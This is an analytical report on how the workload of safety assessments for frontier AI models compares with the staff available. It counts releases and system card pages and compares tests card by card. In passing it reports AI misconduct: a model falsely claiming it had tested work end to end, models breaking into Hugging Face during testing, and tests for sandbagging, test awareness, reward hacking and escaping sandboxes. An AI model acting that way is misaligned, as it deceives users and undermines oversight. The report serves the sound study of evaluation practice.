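# Growth of safety assessment workload across frontier AI models and products, compared with staff

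## What a safety assessment is and how its workload can be measured

A safety assessment consists of the tests, expert reviews and written judgement of the risks used to decide whether an AI model or product is safe enough to release or keep in use. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time of its release. Before a developer releases one, its staff test what the model can do and experts try to misuse it. AI companies began publishing policies for this work in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. METR is an independent evaluator, an organisation outside developers and government that tests models.

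Developers assess the safety of new models, updates, products that run on a model, and fine-tuned versions, which are models with further training for a special purpose. Each of these that receives its own safety assessment counts as one assessed item. People still do much of the work on each item, so it matters whether the number of items is growing faster than the number of staff. Comparing the two requires knowing roughly what the staff do.

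### Between a finished model and its release

Much of the testing concerns dangerous abilities. In the twelve policies that METR compared, the abilities covered most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable models. Nine of the policies set thresholds, or levels of ability at which the developer has to add protections, in advance. Testers then try to find out whether a model has reached them.

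The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report on common practice, describes methods of testing for dangerous capabilities that require different amounts of work. The quickest compares the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that already passed as safe. A more demanding method focuses on a single skill that experts think is a bottleneck for attackers, such as practical laboratory work. The most realistic method, and by far the most laborious, simulates a long stretch of an attack. Novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model helped.

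Developers report the safety assessment of a model or product in a document called a system card, or sometimes a "model card". Even when a test is automatic, someone has to judge what the result means. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, Astra scored 63% on biology questions about hands-on know-how, well below the 80% threshold that OpenAI had taken from experts. But the model had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI also suspects that the test has become too easy to be very informative.

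Testers also attack the safeguards, meaning the model's training to refuse harmful requests and the separate filters that block them. OpenAI ran a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, and then used automated attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. Testers have to repeat some of these tests for each deployment surface, a setting in which people or programs use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, has separate prompt injection results for coding, computer use and web browsing. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect the model.

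A safety assessment also examines how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it ignores limits, deceives its users or deliberately does badly on a test. For this, Anthropic used an automated audit, reviewed training data and monitored the model in internal use. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and compared how many flags for serious misbehaviour Astra and its predecessor received.

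Expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model, is slower and harder to automate. Anthropic asked its panel to rate how much the model had helped in each scenario, from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0, and it isn't obvious how to average such different judgments.

An assessment ends with a written report and a decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reads two internal reports, one of them on safeguards, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The public sees less than these groups do. For instance, the safeguards chapter of the Astra card summarises a fuller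 internal report that includes details useful to attackers. For an update or a product, a developer may publish only an addendum, a shorter document that extends an existing card.

Some of this work is done before the finished model exists, though. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, and OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

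### Who does the work

Developers do most of the assessment work themselves. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers keep the people who assess a model separate from those who build it. Some also separate the assessors from whoever makes the final decision, so that technical staff don't directly feel the pressure of a launch.

Independent evaluators tend to examine specific questions. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, and Irregular, a security company, ran three sets of hacking tests on Astra.

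Government bodies can add national security expertise that private testers usually lack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is CAISSI, formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. Government tests do not certify that a system is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which UK AISI published before its name change, called the science too young for that.

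Developers, independent evaluators and governments all take part in pre-deployment testing, which is testing before release. How much an outside evaluator can do depends heavily on the testing window, the time it has with the model before release. UK AISI tested how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and OpenAI published the results and their limits. The institute finished four tests but was unable to complete those in which the model works as an agent, and it warned that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

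The role of outside evaluators is also changing. Until recently, they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that start inside a company during development. In September 2026, frontier developers promised outside evaluators employee-like access, a step that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they give less access than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Embedding evaluators makes workload harder to measure, because they work hours that don't belong to any particular release.

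### Work that repeats and work that carries over

Some of the work has to be repeated for every model: setting up the tests, investigating odd results, running red-team sessions and writing the card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through Anthropic's next card section by section, and many of the headings are the same as before: catastrophic risks, cyber, safeguards and agents.

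Automated tests still require human work. UK AISI estimated that it could run its lightest, fully automated tests within a few days, but that the whole process took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Its heaviest tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of human volunteers, could take several weeks.

Building a test is different, because a developer can do it once and use the test on many models. For a biology test called TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had PhD scientists write out 52 laboratory procedures that they had personally used, then write three questions about realistic mistakes in each. Independent experts reviewed the questions, and another 12 people with PhDs took the test to provide a human score for comparison. Work on how an attack might unfold also carries over to later models. OpenAI, for example, brought 25 scientists and biosecurity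 specialists together for two days to prepare for abilities that its models do not yet have. UK AISI wrote Inspect, a general software framework for running tests, and made it free for others to use.

Reusing a test saves work only while the test remains useful. OpenAI already thinks that TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates safer models from riskier ones. It is also retiring two older tests of biological design and has introduced three new ones. Anthropic had to update a virology test to suit the settings of newer models, then check that the new version still measured the same thing. Because tests need updating and replacing, a fair estimate would spread the work of building each one over the models it was used on.

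Developers can also skip some of the work. Under tiered testing, the most capable models get the full set of tests and the rest get a reduced set. Anthropic may leave out its most laborious studies for a model that doesn't push the frontier, on the grounds that they probably wouldn't change the verdict. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers run large attack simulations periodically and apply the findings to several models. A company could therefore release three models within a few months and fully assess only one.

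### Stand-ins for the missing hours

The ideal way to measure workload would be to add up the hours spent on assessments, but developers don't publish them, and we can only guess why. Many employees probably split their time between assessing a model, improving it and doing research, so the company itself may not know the total. Staffing is also commercially sensitive, and a low number would be embarrassing. Finally, a system card is meant to inform people about a model, and hours of labour are a poor guide to whether the model is safe.

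Developers occasionally publish details that allow an estimate of the labour in a single test. Anthropic reported an exercise in which five PhD biologists, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. If each biologist worked the full time, that comes to 80 hours, excluding the time of their partners, the graders and the people who designed the exercise. The exercise was one of many tests on that model.

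Nearly everything else has to be measured by proxy. The easiest proxy to find is the number of assessed items, but a count gives a minor update the same weight as a new frontier model. The count also depends on what is treated as one item. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single model with two levels of safeguards, and they share a card. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added appendices on two more models and an agent product. That could count as one document or as four items, and legal rules on when a changed model counts as new may lead to a different count.

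The length and scope of system cards give a rough idea of the effort behind each item, but page counts don't directly measure hours of work. They can overstate safety work, since about 40 pages of Anthropic's card report how well the model does at tasks such as coding and office work, which is arguably closer to marketing than to safety. They can also understate it, because Anthropic may write less about a danger once it has protections in place.

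Testing windows are useful because outside testers sometimes disclose them. But they measure only calendar time, and a two-week window could involve two people or twenty.

Budgets mix wages with computing costs, so spending can rise sharply without adding anyone to read the results. Headcount is a better measure, but a "safety team" may include researchers who never assess a release, and the figure leaves out outside workers. Anthropic, for example, gets some of its safety evaluation and adversarial testing from workers on outside data platforms, who presumably aren't counted in its headcount.

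### The comparison, and why it matters

The workload grows with the number of items assessed and the hours each one needs, and it shrinks as automation and reuse reduce those hours. The workload-to-staff ratio is the human hours of assessment work needed in a period divided by the staff hours available for it. If the ratio rises, the work is growing faster than the staff time available. Counting items is not enough to measure workload, because the number of items could double while the hours for each fell by half, leaving the total hours unchanged.

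A developer with a rising ratio has to hire, automate or test less. Hiring is slow when the job requires a virologist or someone who can judge whether a model's cyberattack would work in practice, so it helps to foresee a shortage. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call it the "reinstatement effect" when new technology creates new tasks for people, partly offsetting the work it takes over. Safety assessment seems to be an example, but only as long as people do the assessing rather than other AI models.

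Oversight rules may require more assessors than there are. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits by AI evaluators. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework that matches its safety practices to California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. More staff would not remove those doubts, but too few would make them worse. Apollo Research similarly says that evaluators inside the companies may achieve little if they get too few resources. An overstretched assessor can still deliver a report by launch day, and the people who rely on it may be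 unable to tell what was skipped.

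## Counting the model releases

Releases are the easiest part of the workload to count because developers announce them. But a release can be a new flagship, a small, cheap model for routine work, or a slightly changed version of a recent model, and lists of models differ in which of these they include. The yearly number of releases either quadrupled or fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2025, depending on the list.

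### What the published counts include

The strictest lists contain only flagship models and major new versions. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted these for five developers from the start of 2023 to June 2026, including 13 for Anthropic, 11 for OpenAI and 8 for Google. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, uses a looser rule and counts every named language model from ten developers. The broadest lists cover notable models from any organisation, including universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts this way, using a database that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

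Some people instead measure the time between releases. One investor's series, for instance, gives the median number of days between consecutive releases, pooled across several developers.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases by ten developers (Keenable) | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 by 31 July |
| Notable models from all developers (Stanford HAI) | 119 | 98 | 95 | no figure yet |
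| Median days between releases, pooled (investor's series) | 37.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 11 (early 2026) |

The Stanford figures rest on the best-documented data, but they count notable models across the whole field, not the assessment work at each company. Epoch AI's *AI Models* classes a model as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, gathered over 1,000 citations, came into wide use or had historical importance. Citations take years to build up, so the totals for recent years may still rise. Stanford HAI warns that the totals can change between editions as Epoch AI adds models, and that the list is a manual selection, not a census. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies whose assessment staff are in question, together account for only 38 of the 95 notable models of 2025, so a fall in the total is very weak evidence about the work at any of the three.

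Epoch AI also flags a smaller group of "frontier" models, which were in the top ten by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) when they were released. This group seems closer to what we want to count, though Epoch AI often has to estimate the compute because leading developers have stopped publishing many details of how they train their models. Size is also an unreliable guide to how much testing a model needs. Claude Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's small, fast model, but according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company assumes it could be of real help to someone with modest technical training who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon.

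Keenable's count fits the question better because it covers only general language models, not fine-tuned versions or image, audio and video models. Its data come from a tracker on a personal website, so it deserves less trust than Epoch AI's database. Taken at face value, it shows fast growth that is slowing. Releases rose by about 160% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. The 55 releases up to the end of July 2026 are a rate of about 94 a year, which would be a rise of only 12% from 2025.

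Some of the early growth also came from new companies. Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, accounts for 32 of the 223 releases in Keenable's data, which go back to 2018. Even a fixed set of developers can include newcomers like Mistral if it was chosen with hindsight.

SwiftAlerts' strict rule yields so few releases that adding or dropping one model changes a company's yearly rate by around a fifth. In the year to June 2026, SwiftAlerts counted six releases by Anthropic, five by OpenAI and four by Google. The rule excludes "point releases", meaning minor version numbers, but the count includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also seems to leave out Claude Fable 5, which came out 11 days before the article. By this count, Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled, while Google's stayed flat until a burst in the spring of 2026. The direction is plausible,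 but the counts are too small to establish that Anthropic's rate tripled.

Automated catalogues can also badly overcount releases. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days. These appear to be eight models listed four times each, as an ordinary version, a "Pro" version, and a "batch" version of both, which handles requests in bulk at a lower price. One entry is GPT-5.6 Terra Pro. DemandSphere's *Changelog*, the log of a more careful tracker, records that OpenAI's documentation has no such model and that pricing websites seem to have invented the name.

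DemandSphere explains each of its counting decisions, which makes it easy to see how a rule changes the total. Its tracker grew from 100 models on 27 August 2026 to 121 on 8 October. During that time it added three developers, and on 3 September it decided to list restricted versions of a model separately, so Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 count as two models.

### Why gaps between releases can mislead

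If three developers each release a model every 60 days, a new model appears every 20 days on average. If three more developers join on the same schedule, the average gap falls to 10 days, even though no developer is releasing models faster. This could partly explain why the gap in the investor's series fell from 37.5 days to 11.

Releases in the same series slowed in 2025, with the median gap rising from 13.5 days to 17, while Keenable's count rose by half. The two sources probably track different sets of models. Keenable also reports its result as an average gap between releases, which fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 4.3 in 2025, but this is the length of the year divided by the number of releases, so it adds no evidence beyond the count.

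The gaps between releases, pooled across developers, matter to UK AISI and METR because they test models from several companies. It makes little difference to them whether a busier schedule comes from each developer releasing models faster or from more developers releasing them. For a single developer's staff, only that developer's releases count.

Another approach is to count only the models that took the overall lead on benchmarks. These are the most likely to need the full set of tests, since nobody has assessed anything as capable before. Keenable took 27 such models from a single benchmark index and averaged the gaps between them five at a time. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. The lead was therefore changing about nine times as often at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, and about five times as often by July 2026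 as at the end of 2024.

### A count from the developers' own lists

The developers' own pages allow a more direct count for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The rule here is to count each general-purpose text model with a new name or version number that ordinary customers could use by the end of November 2026. Large and small models count separately. The count leaves out:

- open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models for images, voice or robotics
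- models specialised for one field, such as coding, cybersecurity or biology
- "Pro", "Instant" and "Thinking" versions of a model already in the count
- updates that keep the old name, and models that only approved customers can use

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 12 |
| OpenAI | at least 9 | 13 |
| Google | 7 | 9 |
| Total | at least 23 | 34 |

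Anthropic's figures are the firmest. Its *Model deprecations* page lists the models offered to developers. The older models have dates in their technical names, and by the same rule these give five models for 2024. Most of the newer names have no date, but Anthropic promises not to retire each model before a certain day, which appears to be exactly a year after release. For Haiku 5.5 that day is 7 October 2027, and the Transparency Hub confirms that the model came out in October 2026. The table's total of 12 models for 2026 counts each of the three pairs of Fable and Mythos models once. Counting them separately would give 15.

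OpenAI's release record is less complete. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives exact dates for the models it released to developers in the summer and autumn of 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. For earlier models, the main record is OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which focus on ChatGPT. They have no entry for the launch of GPT-5.5, which LMMarketCap dates to 24 April 2026, and they omit some small models that OpenAI sold only to developers. The true total for 2025 is therefore probably above nine, and the rise since then is probably smaller than it looks.

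The dates of OpenAI's numbered releases don't show a steady speed-up. 9to5Mac dates GPT-5 to August 2025, GPT-5.1 to November and GPT-5.2 to December. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, followed by GPT-5.5 after 50 days, GPT-5.6 after another 76 and GPT-6 Astra after another 56. GPT-6.1 Sol came only 26 days after Astra, but it was a cheaper model rather than a new flagship.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Google's models with the date Google last updated each card, so a model dated 2025 may have first appeared in late 2024. The page omits Gemini 4 Carbon, which is in Google Cloud's *Google models* and in the table. Six of Google's nine models in 2026 belong to Flash and Flash-Lite, its faster and cheaper lines. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came out less than three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash, and DemandSphere notes that Google built it on Gemini 3.7 Flash rather than on a new base.

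Together, the three developers released perhaps a third to a half more models in the first eleven months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic's increase is the largest and the most certain. The pace also picked up during the year, with 19 models released in the first seven months and 15 in the next four.

Releases also cluster. Nine of the 34 models came out between 1 September and 7 October, including three on 22 September. Yearly totals don't show this clustering, but it matters a great deal to staff because they can't postpone testing for a September release until December.

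Models also differ in how much assessment work they require. Anthropic checked Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities with automated tests alone, because the model was not at the frontier. Opus 5.5 also got expert red-teaming, and METR tested its ability to do AI research. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on the results for Opus 5.5, because the weaker model presumably had not reached the higher risk thresholds if the stronger one hadn't. A strict count is therefore a better guide to demand for scarce experts, while a count of every named model is a better guide to the routine work that each release brings. Neither count includes the work added by addenda, product cards and minor updates.

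### Models that never reach ordinary customers

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and deprecated it on 9 June without opening it to ordinary customers. The table above therefore omits it, though Anthropic still had to assess it. Restricting access doesn't necessarily reduce testing much, since developers often restrict a model because its abilities are worrying.

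Such releases are now common. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber and a biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind, only to approved organisations, and Google keeps cybersecurity versions of both Gemini 4 models behind an allowlist. Other models are restricted at first and become more widely available later. Gemini 4 Argon went first to vetted cyber defenders, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reported that Astra also launched first for selected organisations. These staged releases can be dated in more than one way. OpenAI's changelog lists Astra under 3 September, while DemandSphere puts general availability at 8 September.

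Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to count. Epoch AI's database has a category for unreleased models, and the *Models Table*, a list of more than 800 language models, marks those that the developer has not released. But a list can include an unreleased model only if somebody has disclosed it, so a company could use several for months without their appearing in these figures.

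Some assessments also end with no release. DemandSphere mentions a report, which OpenAI has not confirmed, that OpenAI scrapped a planned GPT-6.1 Astra after concerns in internal testing. If the report is true, the assessment worked as intended but adds nothing to the release count. In a smaller, confirmed case in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags.

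Intermediate versions are probably the largest omission from the count. When a developer tests snapshots during training, one release can involve several rounds of tests. If the number of rounds per release stayed the same, the count would be too low by the same factor every year and would still measure growth correctly. But that number may well be rising, now that OpenAI also requires tests before wide internal use.

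### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." His argument is about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Such a model can do damage before release if it is capable enough and has some way of acting on other computers. A developer may give it both during training or internal testing, in which case an assessment just before release would come too late.

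In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Thurrott attributes the attack to an internal research model, a kind of model that a list of releases leaves out. Because such harm can happen during testing, the testers' work has to include securing the test environment as well as running the tests.

The argument is weaker for misuse. An attacker can't get help with a biological weapon from a model they can't access, unless someone steals it or an insider helps. Each release changes who can access the model, so it still makes sense to test refusals and filters for each release. Release counts therefore remain a reasonable proxy for that part of the work.

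For misaligned behaviour, however, release counts are at best a lower limit on the workload, and they can fall while the work grows. A developer that becomes worried about a model may hold it back, run more tests on it and release fewer models that year. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes (closed-off test environments) and monitoring would all help, though none would solve the underlying problem. All of these measures require work, little of which depends on how many models a company releases.

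Monitoring is the clearest example of safety work that continues in months when a company releases nothing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, much as it already did for internal use. Computers do most of the checking, but people still have to investigate serious alerts, and the number of alerts depends on how much the model is used and how it behaves.

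## Measuring the length and scope of system cards

A count of releases gives every model the same weight. System cards can help correct this by showing how many tests a model went through, since more tests usually mean more work. Anthropic's cards grew from a few pages in mid-2024 to 319 pages in June 2026. Later cards were shorter, even though Anthropic kept releasing more capable models.

### How long the cards are

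Several of the page counts come from write-ups published when the cards came out. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives 150 pages for Opus 4.5. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 for Opus 4.6, and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 232 for Opus 4.7. The longest card, shared by Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has 319 pages according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

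For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, the table gives the page where the last entry in the contents list begins, so both cards are probably a few pages longer. The figures marked "about" are less certain than the rest.

| Date | Anthropic model | Pages in card |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | a few |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | about 120 |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | about 149 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 150 |
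| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 212 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | about 244 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 232 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | at least 193 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | at least 210 |

The first row makes the growth look faster than it was, because the Claude 3.5 Sonnet document was only an addendum to an earlier card. Among the later cards, the growth rate depends heavily on which ones are compared. Fable 5's card is about 2.7 times as long as Claude 4's, which came out just over a year earlier, while Fable 5.1's is only about 1.4 times as long as Sonnet 4.5's, from roughly a year earlier.

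Weaker models can explain only part of the drop in card length after June. Opus 5 was less capable overall than Fable 5, so a shorter card makes sense. But Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model when it came out, and its card is still about a third shorter than Fable 5's.

The total number of pages has grown more steadily than the length of each card. Anthropic's three main cards of 2025, for Claude 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, total about 419 pages. The five 2026 cards with firm page counts total at least 1,166, which excludes the cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Even if Anthropic's smaller 2025 cards added another 150 pages, the total would have at least doubled, and most of the increase would come from publishing more cards.

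A card's length can also change after publication. Anthropic added a section on a web-browsing benchmark to the Opus 4.5 card on the day of release. Two days after Fable 5's release, it rewrote its description of some of the model's safeguards throughout the card. A careful count should therefore include the date of the card's version as well as the model's release date.

### What fills the pages

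The table below groups the chapters of three Anthropic system cards from 2026 by subject, with page counts taken from their contents lists. A count may be off by one where two chapters share a page.

| Subject | Fable 5 (June) | Opus 5 (July) | Fable 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, automated AI research and overall risk | 42 | 23 | 31 |
| Cyberattacks | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Harmful requests and sensitive topics | 18 | 17 | 18 |
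| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Alignment | 119 | 41 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 29 | 27 |
| Capability benchmarks | 56 | 43 | 40 |
| Summary, contents and introduction | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| Appendix | 13 | at least 3 | at least 5 |

The first five rows cover the safety assessment itself. They take up 202 of the 319 pages in the Fable 5 card and 125 of at least 210 in the Fable 5.1 card, or about 60% of each. Capability benchmarks take up nearly a fifth, which would not distort the growth rate much if that share stayed constant.

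The number of pages on alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers intend, varies far more than for any other subject. It rose from 29 in the Claude 4 card to 65 in the Sonnet 4.5 card and 119 in the Fable 5 card, then fell to 41 in the Opus 5 card. The Fable 5.1 card has 70 fewer pages on alignment than the Fable 5 card, which is about two thirds of the difference in their total length.

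Much of the growth since 2024 comes from subjects that had little or no place in a document of a few pages:

- **Model welfare.** Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances and looks for signs of distress, in case their experiences matter morally. This is real work for somebody, but it doesn't tell anyone whether the model is dangerous, so the safety count should leave it out.
- **Prompt injection.** The Fable 5 card has about eight pages on it.
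- **Awareness of being tested.** A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes good results harder to trust. The Fable 5 card has 14 pages on measuring this awareness and suppressing it inside the model. It has another 11 on "grader awareness", in which the model reasons about how its work will be scored.
- **Reward hacking.** This means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the developer wanted. It takes up only about a page of the Fable 5.1 card, where it shares a heading with lying.

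Some of these subjects are new because the models can do new things. For example, developers only had to test whether a hostile web page could hijack a browser agent once browser agents existed. Tests for whether a model knows it is being tested instead check whether the other tests still work. They add work without covering any new danger, and a developer can't easily drop them while test awareness remains a problem.

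Real incidents also create new work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes broadening the company's alignment tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Fable 5.1, after disclosures about how its models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

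### Two cards compared test by test

Counting tests avoids some of the problems with counting pages. The cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are useful to compare because they cover successive models in the same line. They came out only 12 weeks apart, on 9 June and 1 September 2026, so comparing them shows how quickly Anthropic changes its tests but not how the number of tests has grown over a year.

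The count includes each test or investigation that has its own heading in the contents list. It excludes introductions, conclusions, illustrative examples and the chapter on model welfare. The automated behavioural audit counts as one test, regardless of how many separate findings it has, and so does the monitoring of the model's internal activity. A new version of a benchmark counts as a repeated test.

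| Subject | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Repeated | New | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and automated AI research | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful requests and sensitive topics | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment | 34 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| All safety tests | 67 | 47 | 39 | 8 | 28 |
| Capability benchmarks | 49 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 21 |

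A few matches are debatable. For example, Anthropic reported a "self-preference evaluation" for Fable 5 and one on "self-recognition bias" for Fable 5.1. The table counts the second as new, but it may be largely the same test under another name. A stricter or looser matching rule would change the totals but probably not the overall pattern.

Both cards report 33 safety tests outside alignment, and 28 of those in the second card are repeated from the first. Most of these tests seem to be a standard set that Anthropic runs on each model. The cyber tests changed the most. Anthropic stopped reporting CyberGym, two rounds of testing by UK AISI and a public bug bounty, and added a benchmark called ExploitGym along with three tests of what the model's safeguards block and allow.

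Most of the alignment tests in the June card do not appear in the September card, including tests for lying about identity, hiding a password and accepting false premises. The core of the alignment chapter, which covers pilot use, the review of training data, the automated audit and outside testing, took up 29 pages in June and 28 in September. Coverage of the other specialised tests, including those that examine the model's internals, fell from 85 pages to 17.

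A missing heading doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped a test, so the contents lists don't show whether it did much less alignment work on Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have folded the results into another section, relied on a test of an earlier model, or found nothing worth reporting. It may also have cut back on specialised tests to keep up with its release schedule.

The reduction also seems to have been at least partly temporary. The Fable 5.1 card has no heading for tests by UK AISI, but November's card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed, includes them again. Judging by the section numbers in that review, the part on abilities that could help a model evade oversight had at least nine subsections, compared with four in September. Anthropic also added tests of whether the model escapes from its test environment, protects its goals from being changed by training, or publishes harmful content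 to public software registries.

New tests take the most work, but ten of the 14 tests counted as new in the Fable 5.1 card had already appeared in the Opus 5 card in July. The other four first appeared in September, and three of them are safety tests. Some tests also disappear quickly. Anthropic introduced CyScenarioBench with Opus 5, but the next card, less than six weeks later, had no heading for it.

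Repeated tests can take extra work too. At least seven of the 28 repeated capability benchmarks were revised versions, such as Terminal-Bench, which went from version 2.1 to 4.0. Anthropic may have to run older models on a revised test to make the scores comparable.

### Why pages are not hours

Some of the most laborious tests take up very little space in system cards. In the Fable 5 card, the biological tests that people carried out take up about one page, and the automated ones take up 10. In the Fable 5.1 card, the tests that people carried out take up two pages, and the automated ones take up 11.

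Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2 shows how much work a passage like this can represent. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes, the exercise had one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Participants appear to have had 16 hours each. If they all used the full time, the exercise took 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks for one person, not counting grading. The crop disease exercise for Mythos 5.1 took at most 80 hours of biologists' time.

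The contents list of the Opus 5 card has no section for biological tests carried out by people. Leaving out such a study could save weeks of work but would shorten the card by only a page or two.

Outside testing takes up little space too. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The card contains a summary of this work. In the Fable 5 card, the corresponding section is about a page long, and so is the section on the bug bounty, in which outsiders look for ways around the model's safeguards. The bug bounty section could be the same length whether ten people took part or a thousand.

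Other pages require hardly any work because a program can produce them in seconds. For example, the appendix to the Fable 5 card has about four pages for a blocklist used with a single benchmark, and nine pages of results for individual questions from the welfare interviews.

Much of the variation in length is an editorial choice. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic spent about six pages on the model's weaknesses compared with human researchers, with five detailed examples. In one, the model falsely told its user that it had tested some work from end to end. The equivalent section for Fable 5.1 is about a page long. Staff had to find and check the five examples, but they may have found just as many for the later model and left them out.

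Reused text also adds pages, though probably not many. The paragraph about workers on outside data platforms is nearly identical in all three cards, and Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the introduction to the Fable 5.2 card. But the introductions are only two or three pages long, so reused text there can't explain a difference of 100 pages. There is more repetition in the tests, where the headings and methods stay the same and the results change. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* focuses on areas of change because the cards have become so frequent.

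The objection that pages are not work is therefore mostly right. Automated tests produce many more pages per hour of human work than exercises with people do, so the errors are systematic and don't average out over many cards as random errors would. If a developer automates more of its testing, its cards can get longer while its staff work fewer hours. Replacing ten automated tests with one large study of human volunteers has the opposite effect.

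### The material outside the cards

A system card is also only part of what Anthropic publishes about a model's safety. Under its current policy, the company releases a card with each model and, less often, a risk report that covers all its models. The card records how the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole argument.

These reports began as an experiment with Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, which covers the state of risk in early summer 2025. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August, sent it to reviewers, and revised it in response. It published a separate sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, a few days after the system card. An early general risk report by Anthropic, apparently from the same month, is at least 102 pages long.

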